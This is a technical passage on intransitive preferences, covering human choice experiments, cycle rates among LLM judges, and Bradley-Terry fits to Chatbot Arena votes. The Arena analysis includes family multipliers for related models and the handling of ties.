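The cycle comes from how the annotator combines the attributes. If the annotator added up the ratings instead, each response would have one total (here 6 for all three), and choices based on totals are always transitive, even if some attributes carry more weight than others. Counting attributes ignores the size of each difference. Another annotator might give large differences extra weight, for instance by squaring each difference before adding. B then beats A, because B's lead of 2 on brevity counts for 4 and A's two leads of 1 together count for only 2. By the same arithmetic, C beats B and A beats C, which makes a cycle in the opposite direction.

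Choosing the response that wins on more attributes produces a cycle only if the attributes conflict in a particular way. If the rankings of three responses on three attributes were independent and random, 1 triple of responses in 18 (5.6%) would form a cycle. The share would be lower if responses that are good on one attribute tend to be good on the others. But such conflicts are easy to find by searching. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures of language models, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as voters, and tries every set of three measures. In 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, at least one set puts three models in a cycle. This result comes from searching many combinations, and it doesn't involve human choices.

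Two attributes are enough to produce a cycle if the annotator overlooks small differences. Suppose response A is 300 words long with 90% of its claims correct, B is 200 words with 85% correct, and C is 100 words with 80% correct. An annotator who doesn't notice a five-point gap in accuracy takes the shorter response, so B beats A and C beats B. The annotator does notice the ten-point gap between A and C, so A beats C. This seems a plausible way to judge long responses, where small errors are hard to spot.

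Annotators might also use different criteria for different pairs. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) gives the example of someone who prefers sentence 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 for their grammar, but 3 to 1 for its fluency. Asking about grammar alone would remove this kind of cycle. Most preference data for reward models consists of overall judgments, which leave the choice of criterion to the annotator.

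### The dispute over individual choosers

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people choose in cycles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. A person might take the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, where the chances are nearly equal, but notice the difference in chances between the two extremes and take the safer gamble. Tversky selected eight of 18 participants after a preliminary session and had them choose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times, with unrelated choices in between. He took a person to prefer whichever gamble they chose more than half the time, and concluded that several participants had intransitive preferences.

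Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reject this inference in *Transitivity of Preferences*. Someone who picks different options on different occasions may have a transitive ranking each time, but not the same one. Suppose the annotator with the three responses judges each comparison on a single attribute, chosen at random. The ranking from best to worst is A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on tone. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. These rates violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though the annotator uses a transitive ranking in every comparison.

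Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different condition. If every choice follows some transitive ranking, and only the ranking varies, then for any three items

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1.$$

For example, if someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, at least 80% of their rankings must have the order A, B, C, so they must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 70% would satisfy weak transitivity, but no mixture of rankings could produce it. The annotator who draws an attribute at random is exactly at the limit, because they choose A over B and B over C two-thirds of the time each, and A over C one-third of the time, which is the lowest rate possible.

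Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals, some with options designed to elicit cycles. They found violations only about as often as a test at the 5% level would produce by chance. The data are therefore consistent with transitive preferences that vary over time, but they don't prove that the preferences were transitive.

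This defence of human rationality does not make BTL fit, because BTL rules out any cycle in which each response beats the next two-thirds of the time, whatever the cause. The explanation does affect how often individual votes form cycles. If the annotator draws a new attribute for every pair, a third of triples form cycles, which is above the 25% maximum that BTL allows, but if the annotator uses one attribute for all three pairs, none do.

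Regenwetter and colleagues also criticise counting cycles to measure how intransitive people are, because the count depends on which choice is reversed. Suppose a person comparing the numbers from 0 to 101 always prefers the larger one, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100, although in both cases reversing a single choice would restore a perfect ranking. Similarly, with four responses, one reversed choice between the best and the worst puts two of the four triples in a cycle, while a reversed choice between neighbours in the ranking creates none.

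Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, argues that win rates can neither establish nor rule out that individuals choose transitively. Suppose a third of participants rank X above Y above Z, a third choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and a third choose in the opposite cycle. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z, each two-thirds of the time. These rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and the inequality above, even though two-thirds of the participants choose in cycles. Birnbaum also cites evidence that one person's repeated choices are not independent, although the tests by Regenwetter and colleagues assume they are.

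Birnbaum's alternative is to present every pair twice and separate true preferences from errors. In this model, each person has a true choice for each pair and departs from it by mistake with some probability $e$, independently each time. The two answers then differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, whichever option the person truly prefers, so the repeats reveal the error rate. With error rates $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ for the three pairs, a person whose true preferences form a cycle shows that cycle both times with probability

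$$(1-e_1)^2(1-e_2)^2(1-e_3)^2.$$

A person whose true preferences are transitive, and differ from the cycle only on the third pair, shows it both times with probability

$$(1-e_1)^2(1-e_2)^2\,e_3^2.$$

If all the error rates are 20%, these probabilities are 26% and 1.6%. Errors could easily explain a single cycle, but a repeated one is much harder to explain that way.

The data came from *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018), whose 11 sets of three gambles were designed so that preferences might cycle. In one set, gamble X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5, with the three outcomes equally likely. X has a two-thirds chance of paying more than Y, Y has a two-thirds chance of paying more than Z, and Z has a five-ninths chance of paying more than X. Someone who always chose the gamble more likely to pay more would therefore choose in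 a cycle, much like the annotator who counts attributes.

None of the 100 participants showed that cycle both times, but 26 showed the opposite one both times, choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Regret theory, which gives disproportionate weight to large differences, predicts this direction. Birnbaum estimated that 51% of participants truly had this cyclic preference, with a lower confidence limit of 40%. The model behind this estimate fits the data for this set poorly, so the exact figure is doubtful. Still, at the estimated error rates (26%, 10% and 12%), at most about 4% of people with transitive preferences would show this cycle both times by mistake.

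Two other sets also gave convincing evidence of cycles, with estimates of 34% and 38%, and the average over all 11 sets was 18%. Between the two rounds, participants had to rank the three gambles, which may have influenced their second answers. So some people do have repeatable cyclic preferences. The 18% is a poor guide to how common they are elsewhere, because Butler and Pogrebna built the gambles to produce cycles, and Birnbaum notes that earlier experiments with similar choices found fewer.

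### Cycle rates in human judgments of responses

No published study appears to have applied Birnbaum's design to responses from language models, and even a simple cycle rate for human judgments is hard to find. The most promising existing data are the human votes on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports 3,355 human votes on 1,814 pairs of responses. Six models answered at each of the 160 turns, giving 2,400 possible pairs and 3,200 possible triples. By the formula in the previous section, the compared pairs allow at least 1,014 independent checks of BTL. If the pairs without votes are scattered at random, people judged all three pairs in about 1,400 triples.

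Nobody appears to have published the share of those triples that form cycles. Wang, Zhang and Choi report rates for language model judges on MT-Bench but not for the human judges, and they mention the "absence of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences". A human rate from these votes would need careful interpretation, because each pair has fewer than two votes on average and different people may have judged the three pairs in a triple.

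Where one vote is available for every pair among $n$ responses, the calculation is easy. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the classical formula for the number of cycles,

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{w_i}{2},$$

where $w_i$ is the number of comparisons that response $i$ won. The formula works because a triple without a cycle has exactly one response that beats both others, and the sum counts these triples. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is $1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the largest possible number of cycles. Six responses form 20 triples, of which at most 8 can be cycles. Coin tosses would produce 5 on average, for a coefficient of 0.375, so a value well above zero can still be no better than chance.

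There seems to be no published cycle rate for the human summary comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, or for MultiPref, an Allen Institute for AI dataset in which several annotators judge each pair. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions, but they tested transitivity only for language model judges.

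Most of their data could not have shown a cycle. The largest of their three sources contains preferences inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one, the later comment is labeled as preferred. Each comment has a single score, so these labels are transitive by construction. The comments were also written by forum users, not language models.

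Without a direct measurement, it helps to ask how many cycles mistakes alone would produce. Suppose an annotator has a fixed ranking of three responses and errs on each pair with probability $e$. The three votes form a cycle if only the vote between the best and the worst is wrong, or if that vote is right and the other two are wrong. The total probability is

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e),$$

which is half the probability that the annotator answers differently when judging the same pair again. A repeat test on single pairs therefore predicts the cycle rate that a perfectly transitive annotator would show.

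*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 judgments of responses to the same queries, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Changing their choice 32% of the time corresponds to an error rate of 20% and a cycle rate of 16%. For the slight preferences alone, the predicted cycle rate is 21%, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give.

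These figures are rough, because some of the changes may have been moves to the scale's neutral option, "about the same", and some people may really have changed their minds in three days. Even so, a cycle rate of 10% or 15% in human judgments of responses would not be evidence of cyclic preferences.

People judging search results have produced far fewer cycles. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that more than 90% of triples without ties were transitive when the judgments of several crowd workers were combined. It cites an earlier study in which individual judges averaged 99% and none fell below 98%. Random choices would make 75% of triples transitive. By the formula above, a cycle rate of 1 to 2% implies that judges either erred on only about 1 to 2% of pairs or remembered their earlier answers.

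This is the closest human evidence, and it favours transitivity, but search results may be easier to rank than responses. One page is often clearly relevant and another clearly not, while two responses from strong models may both be good and differ in several ways. Combining several workers' judgments also removes much of each worker's individual error.

By contrast, only 32% of judgments were transitive in triples with at least two ties. People who saw no difference between documents 1 and 2, or between 2 and 3, often saw one between 1 and 3. Each document could still have a single score, because people may need a minimum gap between scores before they choose. But differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one, so an analyst shouldn't treat two tied responses as interchangeable.

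### Evidence from language models

Much of the recent evidence on intransitivity comes from language models that act as judges in place of people. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two such judges on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for comparing models, showing each pair of responses in both orders and averaging the results. GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive on 4% of instructions when the three models being compared differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive on 21 to 23% in both cases. When averaged over instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's choices formed no cycle among the models.

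A rate of 21 to 23% is close to what coin tosses would give, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the weaker judge could not tell the responses apart and relied on biases, especially towards one position. A judge that always picks the first response produces a cycle every time if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A. If the order within each pair is random, it produces cycles 25% of the time. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model picked the first response in more than 99% of judgments when shown the same pairs in both orders.

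The rate also depends heavily on how researchers read the judge's output. On MT-Bench, Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, judge every pair in both orders. When they took a verdict from each order and combined the two, 22–23% of triples were intransitive. When they averaged the model's probabilities over the two orders before choosing a winner, the rate fell to 2–4%. Part of the drop probably comes from ties, which can count as violations. The first method produces a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 2–3% to less than 1%.

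Filtering out judgments that change with presentation order can nearly eliminate cycles. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) starts with 800 triples of summaries and keeps only those where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of the remaining triples were cycles. But this filter also tends to remove close calls, where cycles are most likely, and it left some judges with few triples. Zero cycles in 117 triples, for example, is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

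*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a 10.8% rate of intransitivity for Llama 3 8B when it judged responses from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 also contains human ratings, but they were not used to calculate this rate. People have position biases too, but there is no reason to expect those biases to match a model's, so none of these rates can be used as an estimate of the human rate.

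Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied models' own preferences, rather than people's, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items, drawn from 50 in each of four tasks: which joke was funnier, whom a driverless car should sacrifice, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings. Even with the order and wording held fixed, the violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than a single ranking with independent noise could explain. A mixture of several BTL rankings often predicted unseen pairs better than one ranking did.

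These violations can occur without conflicting values. City populations have a correct order, yet most of the models still needed more than one ranking to describe their choices. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third, while the most common one put it 41st. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% on average. The model's errors about Denver were apparently systematic. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human choices in the driverless car task and found three rankings. Those choices come from many people, so the three rankings could belong to different groups. The items are also moral dilemmas, not language model responses.

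Researchers have deliberately built some datasets to contain cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated responses for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It selects sets of three responses in which A is better than B on one criterion, B is better than C on another, and C is better than A on some criterion, then labels the three pairs accordingly. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 examples. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses the same method and adds a version with a fourth response that beats the other three on every selected criterion.

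Such cycles are much easier to find than cycles under majority rule. If three criteria ranked the responses independently and at random, 81% of triples would qualify, compared with 5.6% for the annotator who counts attributes. A triple fails only if all three criteria agree on the best response or on the worst. The datasets are useful for testing whether a model can learn a cycle, since a reward model with one score per response can get at most two of the three pairs right. But each criterion gives a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only because the researchers changed the criterion from one pair to the next.

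## Whether one score per language model fits human votes

People have cast enough votes on whole language models to count cycles directly, and cycles are rare. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) took 244,978 Arena votes on 57 models, treated the model with more votes in each pair as the winner, and found 393 cycles. If coin tosses had decided each pair, about 7,300 of the 29,260 possible triples would have formed cycles. The majorities therefore nearly fit a single ranking, but BTL requires more, because its scores also determine the size of every majority.

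A ranking by BTL score still gets many triples wrong. Among triples whose majorities agree on an order, the BTL ranking matched that order 77% of the time on Arena and 57% on SLAM, a smaller dataset with 2,858 comparisons of 11 models. One reversed pair is enough to make a triple wrong, so if reversals were independent, the ranking would have to reverse only 8% of pairs on Arena and 17% on SLAM to produce these rates. Many of the reversed pairs are probably close contests with few votes. A model that truly wins 52% of the time will get a minority of 100 votes in about 31% of samples, so a low rate of matching triples is compatible with BTL.

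Formal tests reject BTL on Arena votes, although the order of the answers may have influenced Makur and Singh's result. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) added extra predictors to a BTL fit for 129 language models, which improved the fit more than chance would explain (p = 0.001). But richer statistical models predicted Arena votes no better. They scored each method by its log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, so lower is better. A single running score per language model reached 0.6607, a low-rank model with several numbers per language model 0.6611, and the past win rate of each pair 0.6619. On the card game Hearthstone, with far fewer games per competitor, the same low-rank model had a lower loss than the single score (0.6847 against 0.6898). A shortage of votes is therefore unlikely to be the main reason it did no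 better than the single score on Arena.

Rejecting BTL overall doesn't show which votes break it. Choice theory has a candidate.

### Why near-copies should break the product rule

Debreu's objection to Luce's axiom involved three options, but near-copies can also violate the product rule when people choose between two. Suppose listeners like a string quartet and two recordings of one symphony about equally, and one of the recordings has slightly cleaner sound. The choice between symphony and quartet depends mostly on mood, so the cleaner recording might beat the quartet only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for the other recording. Mood doesn't affect the choice between the two recordings, so the cleaner one might win 90% of the time, while the product rule predicts 52%.

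Language models come in families of near-copies, so Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Arena votes. Before using any votes, they sorted pairs of models into four kinds from public names and documentation: versions of one model (GPT-4 from March and from June 2023), sizes of one generation (Llama 3 with 8 and with 70 billion parameters), other models from the same lab, and unrelated models. They then multiplied the score gap by a factor that depends on the kind of pair:

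$$\log \frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j).$$

For unrelated pairs, $k = 1$, which gives BTL. A multiplier above 1 means votes are more lopsided than the scores imply. At $k = 1.37$, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. Because $k$ is positive, it never changes which model is the favourite, so it cannot create a cycle.

Thurstone's model offers one explanation for such a multiplier, because errors that two models share cancel in a comparison. If the errors for two models have the same standard deviation $\tau$ and a correlation $\rho_{ij}$, their difference has variance $2\tau^2(1 - \rho_{ij})$. If unrelated models have correlation $\rho_0$, the multiplier is

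$$k_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_{ij}}}.$$

This holds exactly for normal errors and only approximately for BTL's logistic curve. The nested logit, an economics model that puts similar options into groups within groups, leads to the same equation. It requires the multiplier to be at least as large for more closely related models, so the multiplier for two versions of a model must be at least as large as the one for two sizes, which must be at least as large as the one for other pairs of models from the same lab.

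Fixing the groups in advance leaves only three multipliers to estimate. If every pair had its own $k$, the model could reproduce any set of majorities that follows the ranking, and it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether a pair had a large multiplier or a large score gap.

### The size of the effect

The main data are Arena's log of 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Bakshi and colleagues dropped ties and kept the 2,650 model pairs with at least 50 remaining votes, which left 1.14 million votes.

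| Kind of pair | Pairs | Multiplier, 2023–24 | 95% interval | Multiplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Unrelated models | 2,465 | 1 (reference) | | 1 (reference) |

The likelihood-ratio statistic against BTL is 177.6, and with three extra parameters anything above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level. The variance in win rates between pairs is 1.71 times what independent votes would produce. Dividing by that factor leaves a statistic of 104, still far above 7.8. The intervals come from resampling whole model families. They are wide for versions because the 17 pairs belong to only 12 families, but removing any one family leaves the multiplier for versions between 1.34 and 1.43.

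If the errors for unrelated models are independent, the three multipliers correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20 between related models. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since most developers train on overlapping data with similar methods. If the correlation between unrelated models is 0.3, the correlations between related models rise to 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44.

For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while BTL predicts 60.3% from the two models' results against the same other opponents. In log-odds, the observed advantage is 0.61 and the predicted one is 0.42, so this pair has a multiplier of about 1.45. The gap of 4.4 points amounts to about 340 votes and is about eight times the standard error of the direct win rate.

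If an unrelated model won exactly half its votes against the 8B model and the pattern held, the 70B model would beat the unrelated model 60.3% of the time and the 8B model 64.7% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 64.7% against the unrelated model too. No additive model can fit these win rates, even with a different curve in place of the logistic one. Moderate stochastic transitivity would still hold, because it requires only 50% here.

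### Checks on the result

The multipliers come from a model fitted to all the votes at once, so Bakshi and colleagues also made a comparison without that fit. For every pair of models with at least three opponents in common, they computed the log-odds from the votes between the two. They then estimated the same quantity through each shared opponent, by subtracting one model's log-odds against that opponent from the other's, and averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The direct and indirect estimates use different votes. Under BTL, plotting one against the other should give a line with slope 1.

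The slope is 0.99 for unrelated models, 1.28 for different versions of a model, 1.23 for different sizes and 1.10 for other models from the same lab. Related models tend to be close in strength, and the closest fifth of unrelated pairs also has a slope slightly above 1 (1.08). When Bakshi and colleagues matched unrelated pairs to related pairs on closeness, the slopes for related pairs were still higher by 0.28 (versions), 0.24 (sizes) and 0.11 (same lab), and every interval excluded zero. In one of the starker cases, a preview of Yi-Large, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, won 65% of 229 decisive votes against the final release, though plain scores gave it a 55% chance.

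Timing doesn't seem to explain this pattern. Giving every model a separate score for each week barely changes the multipliers (1.36, 1.23 and 1.13), and unrelated models that joined Arena within two weeks of each other have a multiplier of 0.99. Timing could have mattered because Arena shows a new model frequently after its launch, often against its predecessor, and the other opponents may have faced different voters in other months.

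Pooling over prompts is harder to rule out. As the example with code, fiction and advice showed, BTL can fail on pooled votes even if it holds for each kind of prompt. Relatives probably have similar strengths and weaknesses, so their results could move together from one kind of prompt to the next. Bakshi and colleagues sorted the prompts in two smaller Arena releases into 20 topics and let each model's score vary by topic. The multipliers did not shrink, and in the 2025 release they rose to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24. Broad subject matter therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a topic can still contain very different prompts, and Arena has only one vote per prompt. If voters differ in how much they care about traits that relatives share, that could also produce multipliers above 1.

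The 2025 release covers 53 newer models and about 136,000 votes, a thirteenth as many as the main log. All three multipliers are again above 1, and together they differ significantly from BTL (p = 0.004, or 0.008 after allowing for the extra variation). Individually they are much less certain. With the same 50-vote minimum as in the main analysis, the interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37. The multipliers also don't quite follow the order that the nested logit requires, since the one for sizes is slightly below the one for other models from the same lab, but the intervals are far too wide to draw any conclusion from this. Combining the two releases gives multipliers of 1.35, 1.25 and 1.12, close to the original figures.

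Bakshi and colleagues also replaced the family labels with measurements of the answers. In the 2025 release, pairs of models that used similar words had more decisive votes, with a multiplier of 1.12 for each standard deviation of similarity. Once the fit included wording, the family labels added almost nothing. In the summer 2024 release, similar formatting was the best single predictor, and the labels still helped. In both releases, similarity of wording or format predicted decisive votes better than similarity of meaning. This supports the idea that people judge near-copies on the few details that differ, although the models with similar answers may also have received similar prompts.

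### Ties and what they mean

All of these multipliers leave out ties, and dropping ties could distort the comparison because near-copies tie more often. Voters failed to pick a winner in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, against 35% between unrelated models. Davidson's extension of BTL can handle this. Writing $d$ for the score gap, including any multiplier, it sets

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu},$$

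where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. The odds of a win against a loss are $e^d$ whatever the value of $\nu$. A pair can therefore have many ties and also very lopsided votes when there is a winner, and the Arena votes between relatives have both features.

The multipliers depend somewhat on what counts as a tie:

| Treatment of ties | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
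| Davidson's model, plain ties only | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Davidson's model, all ties | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Half a win for each side | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Counting a tie as half a win hides part of the effect. Suppose a model wins 64.7% of the decisive votes. Its win rate with half-wins is 59.6% if 35% of all votes are ties, but 58.4% if 43% are. Near-copies tie more often, so half-wins make them look more evenly matched, which offsets the more lopsided split of their decisive votes. The effect for versions is the most sensitive to how ties are handled, but no way of handling them brings any multiplier down to 1.

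A voter who chooses "both are bad" might still clearly prefer one of the two answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) treats the vote as a sign that neither answer met the voter's own standard. Of the Arena votes it covers, 18.7% were plain ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". An analyst who merges the two categories mixes judgments about how the answers compare with judgments about whether either is good enough.

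A draw may depend more on the prompt than on the models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, ran four rating systems through three Arena datasets in chronological order, predicting each vote before updating the scores. Skipping the update after a draw improved accuracy by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the system, even though the votes to predict still included draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference. They also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly affected how likely a draw was, except among the widest tenth of gaps, where draws were 4% to 11% less likely.

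They conclude that draws are mostly not evidence of equal ability. The weak relation between draws and rating gaps is poor support for this, because Davidson's model also predicts a weak relation. If equally strong language models tie 35% of the time, Davidson's model predicts that a pair in which one wins 73% of decisive votes will still tie 32% of the time, a relative drop of about 8%. The result on skipped updates is stronger evidence, at least against treating a draw as half a win for each side, which always pulls the two scores together. The prompt effects also fit Bakshi and colleagues' finding that models with similarly worded answers tie more often. On an easy factual question, two models may give nearly the same answer, leaving the voter little to choose between.

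If ties depend on how alike two models' answers are, one tie parameter for the whole leaderboard will not be enough. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) extended a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper, in which people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. They gave each of 3,455 pairs its own tie parameter, built from a few numbers per model. On a held-out tenth of 1.37 million comparisons, using ten numbers per model reduced the typical error in the number of ties for a pair from 67 to 32. With twenty, the error rose back to 66, although the fit to the training votes kept improving. Ties vary from pair to pair in ways that help prediction, but there isn't enough data to learn this variation in much detail.

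### Whether richer models predict better

Ameli and colleagues also allowed the errors for different models to be correlated. Let $c_{ij}$ be the covariance of the errors for models $i$ and $j$. The variance of the difference is then $v_{ij} = c_{ii} + c_{jj} - 2c_{ij}$, and the log-odds become

$$\log \frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = \frac{s_i - s_j}{\sqrt{v_{ij}}}.$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{v_{ij}}$ serves the same purpose as the multiplier $k_{ij}$, but the statistical model must estimate it from votes alone, with no information about which language models are related. To limit the number of parameters, Ameli and colleagues described each language model's errors by one variance and three other numbers, which adds 516 parameters for 129 language models. Many different sets of covariances give the same variances $v_{ij}$, so votes identify only those variances.

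With ties left out, adding the covariances reduced the average log loss on the training votes from 0.6351 to 0.6342. Over roughly 1.1 million decisive votes, this gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 2,000, far more than 516 useless parameters would produce. The benefit disappeared on held-out votes, where the typical error in a pair's number of wins rose from 30.0 to 30.4 and a measure of the distance between predicted and actual win rates worsened from 1.74 to 2.06. When ties counted as half-wins, the error in wins fell slightly, from 27.4 to 27.1, but the distance again got worse. The covariances affected the rankings more than the treatment of ties did, mainly among the weaker models.

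Bakshi and colleagues compared this covariance model with their own correction, which has six parameters: a score multiplier and a tie multiplier for each of the three kinds of relative. They tested both on held-out random votes, later votes, and votes on pairs of language models that were never compared in the fitting data. They also tried a rank-2 model, which can represent cycles and adds four numbers per language model, and a version of an attention-limited model with a separate scale for each pair.

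The differences are tiny. Plain BTL with ties has a log loss of about 1.05 per vote, and the six-parameter correction lowers it by 0.00096, or 0.1%, on random votes from the main log. For votes between models in the same family, the gain is 0.0066. The correction still beat every alternative that learned from votes alone. The rank-2 model and the other flexible alternatives gained at most 0.0002 overall and did worse than plain BTL on unseen pairs. Adding the six family parameters to the covariance model brought it level with the six-parameter correction on the main log, so the improvement came from the family labels.

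If cycles among language models were common and strong, the rank-2 model, which can represent cycles, should have predicted the votes better than it did. The evidence instead suggests that majorities follow the scores but some are larger than the scores predict.

Most of the gain from the family labels comes from predicting ties. On random votes from the main log, the tie multipliers alone supply 0.00091 of the 0.00096 gain. The score multipliers help predict who wins the decisive votes between relatives. For those votes, plain BTL's log-odds are about 9% too close to even (95% interval 6% to 14%), and adding the score multipliers reduces this error to about 4%. A 9% error in log-odds means only that a predicted 60% should be about 61%. The error is smaller than most of the multipliers imply, partly because the plain scores are also fitted to votes between relatives and so absorb some of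 the effect.

### What changes on a leaderboard

On the main log, the correction hardly changes the ranking. The corrected and uncorrected rankings have a correlation of 0.9999, no model moves more than three places, and no two related models swap places. The largest change in a score is 8 points on Arena's scale, where 400 points are odds of 10 to 1, so that model's win rate against an equal opponent changes by about one percentage point. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, and these votes largely determine the scores. In the 2025 release, the version of the correction based on answer similarity changes some models' scores by up to 21 points, which changes their win rate against an equal opponent by up to about three percentage points.

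The multipliers matter more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. The lab could test the new model against many unrelated opponents and compare the two versions' scores, but if voters judge related models more decisively, those scores give the wrong odds however many votes it collects. Bakshi and colleagues simulated this decision using their fitted multipliers. Estimates from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 percentage points off at any number of votes, while about 260 decisive votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 points. With 3,000 votes, the typical error was 0.9 points for direct votes and 2.7 for indirect ones.

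To test whether a lab could reuse multipliers learned from older models, Bakshi and colleagues learned them on the main log and froze them. They then scored the 2025 models using only votes between unrelated models and predicted the votes between relatives. The gain in predicting winners was not clearly above zero (0.00014 per vote, with an interval from −0.0029 to 0.0017). Plain scores put the odds between relatives too close to even, and the frozen multipliers overcorrected, putting them too far from even. A frozen correction based on answer similarity came closer, reducing the typical error in a pair's win rate from 3.1 to 2.8 points, but its gain in predicting winners was not clearly above zero either.

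This test is more inconclusive than failed. Even multipliers fitted to the 2025 votes would have gained only about 0.0004, and the interval is more than ten times as wide as that. Bakshi and colleagues fixed the procedure and the main outcome before running the test, but they had already analysed the 2025 votes for other purposes.

### Whether the result carries over to reward models

Reward models could have a worse version of this problem. Their training data often contains pairs of responses sampled from a single model, and two samples from one model on the same prompt are more closely related than responses from any two models on Arena. If people judge such pairs more decisively than the difference in quality warrants, a reward model will exaggerate the gaps between samples from one model relative to the gaps between responses from different models. DPO would have the same problem because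 it uses one value of $\beta$ for every pair.

But Arena's multipliers pool many prompts, and the pooling may cause part of the effect. Evidence from people judging answers to the same prompt is more limited. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, Bakshi and colleagues correlated the ratings of two answers after removing each model's average. The correlation was 0.50 for versions of the same model, 0.27 for different sizes of the same model, 0.33 for other models from the same lab and 0.14 for unrelated models. The correlated-noise explanation predicts higher correlations between related models, but a shared writing style could also produce them, and the 0.50 is based on only two pairs of models.

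Each PRISM screen offers a set of answers to choose from, so the data can also test Debreu's original prediction that adding a near-copy of one answer should mostly reduce choices of the answer it resembles. Bakshi and colleagues found a clear shift of this kind only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1. When both models' answers were on the screen, the log-odds of choosing an answer from another model over one of the two rose by 0.40 (interval 0.08 to 0.69). They detected no shift for different sizes of one model or for other models from the same lab.

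MultiPref set in advance how often to compare each pair of models, so Arena's uneven sampling cannot explain its results. The multiplier is 1.47 (interval 0.83 to 2.37) for its one pair of model sizes and 1.11 (0.93 to 1.31) for its two pairs of other models from one lab. Both intervals include no effect as well as a larger effect than Arena's.

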